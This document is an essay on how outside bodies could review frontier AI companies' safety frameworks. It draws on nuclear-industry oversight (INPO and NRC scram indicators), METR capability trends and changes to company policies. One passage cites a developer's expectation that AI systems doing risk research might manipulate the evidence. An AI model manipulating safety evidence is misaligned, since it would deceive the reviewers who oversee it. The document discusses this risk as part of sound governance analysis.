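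If a review body based its criteria on what most leading companies do, it could adopt a disputed practice that no one has shown to be safe. For example, GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, indicate that they consider how much risk their models add to what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues count this against a framework because a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for everyone else. The Frontier Model Forum, however, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

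### Reading documents instead of watching people

Companies do not always follow their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to share such results.

Outside scorers can also mark a company down when only the wording of its policy has changed. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could review its decisions. The September 2025 version refers only to an "appropriate governance function", and the company lost marks for the change. The councils may have carried on as before, which a visiting team could check by asking to attend a meeting.

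Assessments of Meta's approach to whistleblowing depended on the evidence considered. SaferAI gave Meta 0% for encouraging staff to speak up because it scored only what was in the framework. The Future of Life Institute looked beyond the framework and found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. INPO's evaluators would also ask staff directly.

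The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official company reports are truthful, and that its method may undervalue safety culture. It left out spending on security for model weights because companies rarely disclose it. An INPO-style visit would add most in these areas.

External audits may soon provide better evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

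### Two readings of a low score

The low scores may show that SaferAI's criteria came too early. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria an aspirational benchmark and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. All twelve companies scored 0% on stating their acceptable risk as a number that combines probability and severity. Because there is no accident record to check such a number against, a company could make one up and score higher without becoming any safer.

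But all twelve also scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Making that promise requires only a decision by the company, not a scientific advance. The same is true of much of governance. G42 scored 90% for its committee of senior managers responsible for risk, while nine of the other companies scored 0%. These scores suggest the companies are falling short of reasonable criteria.

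Stelling and colleagues argue that companies could do much better now, because the best existing practices would together earn 54%, three times the median. This peer ceiling somewhat exaggerates what a single company could achieve. If each of twelve companies met a random half of the criteria, each would score about 50%, but almost every criterion would be met by at least one company, so the ceiling would be close to 100%. Companies outside the leading five also hold the top mark on 16 of the 65 criteria, and they may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

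Still, the ceiling is useful for comparing the areas. In governance it reaches 75%, so good practices exist, but most companies have not adopted them. In risk analysis it is 39%, which suggests that the methods are missing. The shortfall reading therefore fits governance, while the premature reading fits risk analysis better. A single percentage combines both problems, so managers could not tell from it whether their company needed to appoint a committee or fund years of research.

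A company may also score low because it wrote its framework mainly to help its own staff learn and adapt. SaferAI scored the frameworks mainly as promises that outsiders can hold a company to. That use matters more now that California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework.

It is also unclear whether public scores make companies improve. SaferAI released ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Within about two months, xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions of their frameworks that scored lower on several criteria. But Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the next year's index after publishing a more detailed framework, though nobody has shown that the scorecards prompted the new framework.

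## Whether written criteria would freeze practice

AI developers revise their own frameworks often. Critics of an outside body's criteria fear the reverse, that a text companies cannot easily change would tie them to methods that no longer work. This could happen in four ways:

- Companies work to the measure and neglect its purpose.
- They all adopt one method and share its blind spot.
- The technology changes faster than the text.
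- The companies that write the criteria favour their own ways of working.

### Managing the indicator

The nuclear industry and its regulator argued about the effects of measurement for more than fifteen years. Their main dispute was over scrams, which are rapid reactor shutdowns triggered by either the protection system or an operator. A scram usually means something has gone wrong, so a decline in scrams looks like progress. INPO and the utilities began developing performance indicators in 1980, and automatic scrams per reactor fell by a factor of 3.5 over the next eight years. The NRC began using such figures too in 1984.

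INPO's president, Zack Pate, objected to this in a letter of 8 September 1989. Taylor (1989) sent the letter to the NRC's commissioners with a proposed reply, in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*. Pate feared that operators who knew the regulator was counting scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) would hesitate to shut down a reactor that needed it. Of 61 recent NRC assessments of plants, 37 mentioned automatic scrams. Pate compared the NRC's pressure on operators to an aviation regulator pressing pilots to fly on schedule. Operators had been slow to shut down reactors in several events since early 1988, though Pate conceded he could not directly blame NRC pressure.

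He had firmer evidence from maintenance. An NRC regional office had pressed one plant to reduce its backlog of repair jobs, and staff became reluctant to report new defects. INPO's evaluators then found that an exceptionally large share of the defects they spotted were missing from the plant's repair system.

Pate asked the NRC to:

- adopt the ten indicators that the industry had agreed on internationally, and drop its own slightly different definitions;
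- stop emphasising scrams, and stop tracking and publishing the ones that operators triggered by hand;
- stop using other indicators in ways that led utilities to manage the numbers;
- give up trying to define more maintenance indicators;
- tighten its guidance to staff and remove indicators from plant assessments;
- encourage state regulators, some of whom were tying utilities' profits to indicators, to follow the same principles.

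In his October reply to INPO, Taylor refused most of this. The NRC would keep its own indicators, continue studying manual scrams and go on developing maintenance measures. He knew of no plant that had acted unsafely because of the NRC's figures. But he promised clearer guidance for staff and pointed out that the NRC already left manual scrams out of its indicator programme so that operators would not hesitate to use them. NRC staff had themselves found that plants were manipulating maintenance figures, especially where plants had goals to meet and the industry compared their results. Taylor (1991) later sent the commissioners a statement of the NRC's views on the state profit schemes, in *Final Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation*.

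In April 2000 the NRC launched a new oversight process that counted manual scrams. NEI had objected on the industry's behalf less than three weeks earlier. The commissioners kept the indicator but asked for a quick review, according to NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000). NRC's *Use of Manual Scrams as Part of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2008) records that INPO, NEI and WANO then wrote jointly to the NRC. A draft from NRC's *Initiating Event Performance Indicator Task Force* (2000) accepted that the count could inhibit an operator from scramming the reactor manually.

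The NRC therefore spent six months testing a replacement, which counted unplanned shutdowns completed within 15 minutes by any means. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) reports that the plants in the trial recorded the same eight events under both indicators. But the replacement would probably have missed 13 of the industry's 92 scrams in 2000, and it would still have given operators a reason to hesitate, so the NRC kept the original.

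Pate and the NRC both found staff distorting the count of backlogged repairs, which is a measure of process, though neither identified an operator who held back a necessary scram to protect a performance figure. Process criteria therefore have the same weakness as outcome criteria once someone turns them into numbers and compares companies.

The nearest AI equivalent of a manual scram is an engineer cutting off an agent during a test. A review body that rewarded companies for few emergency stops would discourage engineers from making them, and one that rewarded few recorded incidents would discourage record-keeping. INPO avoided this by writing its findings about shortfalls in the work rather than about indicators. A reviewer at an AI company could similarly pick several emergency stops and ask whether each came soon enough.

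### One method, one blind spot

The single set of indicators Pate requested would have made plants easier to compare. Taylor replied with an example of what a narrow count can miss. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant failed twice, three days apart. An operator shut the reactor down by hand each time, so a count of automatic shutdowns would have included neither event. Investigators discovered the first failure only when they looked into the second.

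AI tests can miss things in the same way. Suppose three developers build models with the same hidden danger, and each developer's test has a 20% chance of missing it. If the tests fail independently, all three miss the danger in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. If the developers all use one test that fails in the same way each time, they all miss it in 20% of cases. Real tests have overlapping weaknesses, so variety would help less than this. A developer that finds the danger also protects the others only if it tells them.

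*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin et al., 2024) describes a mistaken assumption shared across the field, that models producing only text could not carry out multi-step projects. In early 2023, AutoGPT and similar programs did this by running a model repeatedly and feeding its output back to it. No internal audit had tested for that beforehand.

Yet reviewers need a common method, or they cannot tell whether two companies' results differ because the models differ or because the tests do. A review body could require one shared test for comparison and a second that each developer designs itself.

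### A hundredfold in two years

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

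At that rate, the growth between two revisions of a criterion is 2 raised to the number of months divided by 3.6:

| Time between revisions | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 2 years | 102 times |

The two-year figure is sensitive to small errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Even a 10% error in the doubling time, in either direction, would put two years' growth anywhere from about 67 to 170 times. The time horizons themselves were less certain, because one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

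These are also benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was growing more slowly than the trend predicted. If Naam is right, the hundredfold figure exaggerates how quickly models are becoming useful at real work, but it would still describe how quickly a criterion based on benchmark scores goes out of date.

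Even specialists struggle to set a number that lasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. METR's tests were by then so close to saturated that the plausible range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

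An outcome criterion goes out of date quickly because it contains a number that models keep approaching. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a danger threshold for hacking that a model crosses when it succeeds half the time on problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. If a model could now do this only on one-hour problems, and that length doubled every 3.6 months, models would cross the threshold in about 11 months. Once every leading model had crossed it, the threshold would no longer help a reviewer tell which was the most dangerous. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, from below 1% to perfect in eight months.

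A process criterion might require the developer to decide in advance how it will respond if a threshold is crossed. Such a criterion works equally well whether the threshold is eight hours or 800 hours.

Process criteria can still become outdated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) anticipates that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A rule requiring a second person to review the evidence would then offer less protection than it does now.

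### Criteria that suit their authors

In his letter, Pate was partly asking the NRC to use the industry's own measures. He argued that they had proved themselves over time and that the NRC's efforts had produced no useful new ones. Taylor answered that the industry's set seemed to cover economic performance as well as safety, while the NRC needed early signs of declining safety. Only four of the NRC's eight indicators had essentially the same definitions as INPO's. Pate's safety concern may have been sincere, but his solution would also have given the industry more control over how the NRC judged it.

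The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face the same temptation. They run their most capable models on computers they control, so they can filter what users ask and what the models answer. A criterion requiring such filters would suit them, but a developer that publishes its model weights could not meet it, because anyone running the model could remove the filter. The criterion might still be justified, since a filter can stop someone from getting help with a weapon. Outsiders could judge it more fairly if whoever wrote it had to say which harm it prevents and whether another safeguard would work as well.

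### What companies did to their own commitments

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months. Anthropic (2026) explains most of the changes on its updates page.

| Version | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Maximum interval between rounds of tests rose from three months to six | Looser timetable, with more time for careful elicitation |
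| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; the threshold for automating AI research split in two | More detailed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separate lists of what Anthropic will do alone and what it recommends for everyone; new public risk reports and safety goals | Weaker promises, more disclosure |
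| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger oversight |

The change in October 2024 shows how hard it is to judge a revision. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted to improve their elicitation. It concluded that a short interval encouraged rushed work, an example of a fixed measure working against its purpose. But at METR's current rate, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by a factor of 3.2 in six months, compared with 1.8 in three. Anthropic may have been right to extend the interval, but it was revising a rule it had just broken.

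The same review showed that one criterion had been set too early. The first policy called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model trained with six times as much computing power became dangerous. Anthropic later acknowledged that it could not confidently predict this with its techniques.

Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, as GovAI describes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy such models without those safeguards. Version 3.0 removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more accountable. It dropped the promise because it worried that less careful rivals would overtake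 it during a pause, though it admits in the current policy that this has not yet happened.

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, covered persuasion as one of its main dangers, as Manheim and colleagues noted. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for a related danger, harmful manipulation, in its September 2025 revision. In that revision, it also stopped naming the councils that reviewed its decisions.

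These commitments kept changing, improving in some respects, such as external review, and weakening in others, often where keeping them would have been expensive. The weakening is a reason to prevent companies from changing some criteria alone, especially those meant to bind a company when compliance costs it money, such as who can halt a training run and whether outside reviewers can publish without interference. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, already has one requirement that companies can't change alone. Signatories must always assess harmful manipulation, whatever their own frameworks cover.

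### Stating the purpose

Criteria that state a purpose and leave the method open, as INPO's usually did, help with lag. They also leave companies less to gain from meeting only the letter of a criterion, and they let different companies try different methods. They do little to stop authors from favouring themselves, because the authors may also judge whether a rival's method is good enough.

Criteria that leave the methods open make developers much harder to compare. Anthropic currently recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models are safe, but it does not specify the tests. It acknowledges that this allows very different views of what good risk assessment is. Two developers could both satisfy the criterion with arguments that no reviewer could rank, which is tolerable for private advice but not for a rating.

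### Expiry dates and new tests

A criterion with an expiry date lapses unless someone makes a case for renewing it. This addresses the problem of criteria lagging behind technology, and it gives outsiders a regular chance to challenge a criterion that mainly suits its authors. But a company that dislikes a criterion could make it lapse by delaying its renewal. It would be safer to let test thresholds lapse automatically and keep criteria about conduct in force until the body votes to change them.

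Expiry also makes it harder to compare one year with the next. The NRC reduced this problem in its scram trial by running the old and new indicators side by side, while plants' official results continued to depend on the old ones. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) set out in advance what the NRC would consider before making a change, including whether plants could report the new figure accurately and whether it would create new bad incentives.

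Replacing the tests themselves, as Hassabis proposes to do perhaps quarterly, deals with lag more directly and makes it harder for developers to train their models for one particular test. However, if a company's models score 60% in March and 40% in June, the drop could mean either that the newer model is weaker or that the new test is harder.

Carrying some tasks over from the old test would help link the two tests, but not much if there are few of them. With ten shared tasks and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points either way. These older tasks are also the most likely to have leaked into training data. Running the previous model on the new test as well would be a better link, provided the developer has kept that model available.

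### A standard that moves by itself

Signatories to the EU's code of practice must adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. METR quotes the code's definition of the term: "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The requirement therefore rises as knowledge improves, even if the text stays the same. The wording also makes it harder for leading companies to treat their current practice as sufficient.

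However, reviewers have to decide where the forefront is, and they may disagree. A developer cannot know for certain in advance whether it complies, and two companies reviewed six months apart may face different requirements under the same wording. METR based its template mainly on the code but says it does not believe the template is state of the art.

The template also shows how to make such a standard more concrete. It calls for light tests each time effective computing power doubles during training, and others when a model gains new tools. It also calls for a full risk assessment of the most capable public models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Tying tests to changes in the model deals with lag better than relying on a fixed schedule alone. Reviewers can also compare companies by whether they tested at the required points, though a company could test at each point and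 still use a poor test.

### A standing board

Manheim and colleagues go further and argue that writing AI audit standards without a permanent body to maintain them is harmful, because it produces inconsistent rules that soon go out of date. They point out that in less than a year ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and create images. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, for instance when better tools for designing biological molecules become available. They want an audit standards board, like those in accounting, that keeps updating its methods, examines how companies develop AI as well as the finished models, and promotes a safety culture.

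Such a board would address the lag, and it could make companies less able to favour themselves if people outside the leading companies had real votes. Manheim and colleagues want the public and people harmed by AI to take part, and they cite the pharmaceutical industry as a warning about companies gaining influence over their regulators. Results would also stay more comparable than under the other remedies, since every company would face the same current version of the criteria. But shared criteria could give every company the same blind spot, so the board would still need to leave room for developers' own tests.

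Manheim and colleagues rely on analogies with other industries, so their case doesn't show that a board could keep up with AI. The NRC had permanent staff, a formal procedure for changing indicators and monthly meetings with the industry, but it still took almost two years, from March 2000 to March 2002, to decide whether to replace its scram indicators. At METR's estimate of the current growth rate, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in that time. A board for AI would therefore need the power to suspend an outdated test quickly, before agreeing on a replacement.
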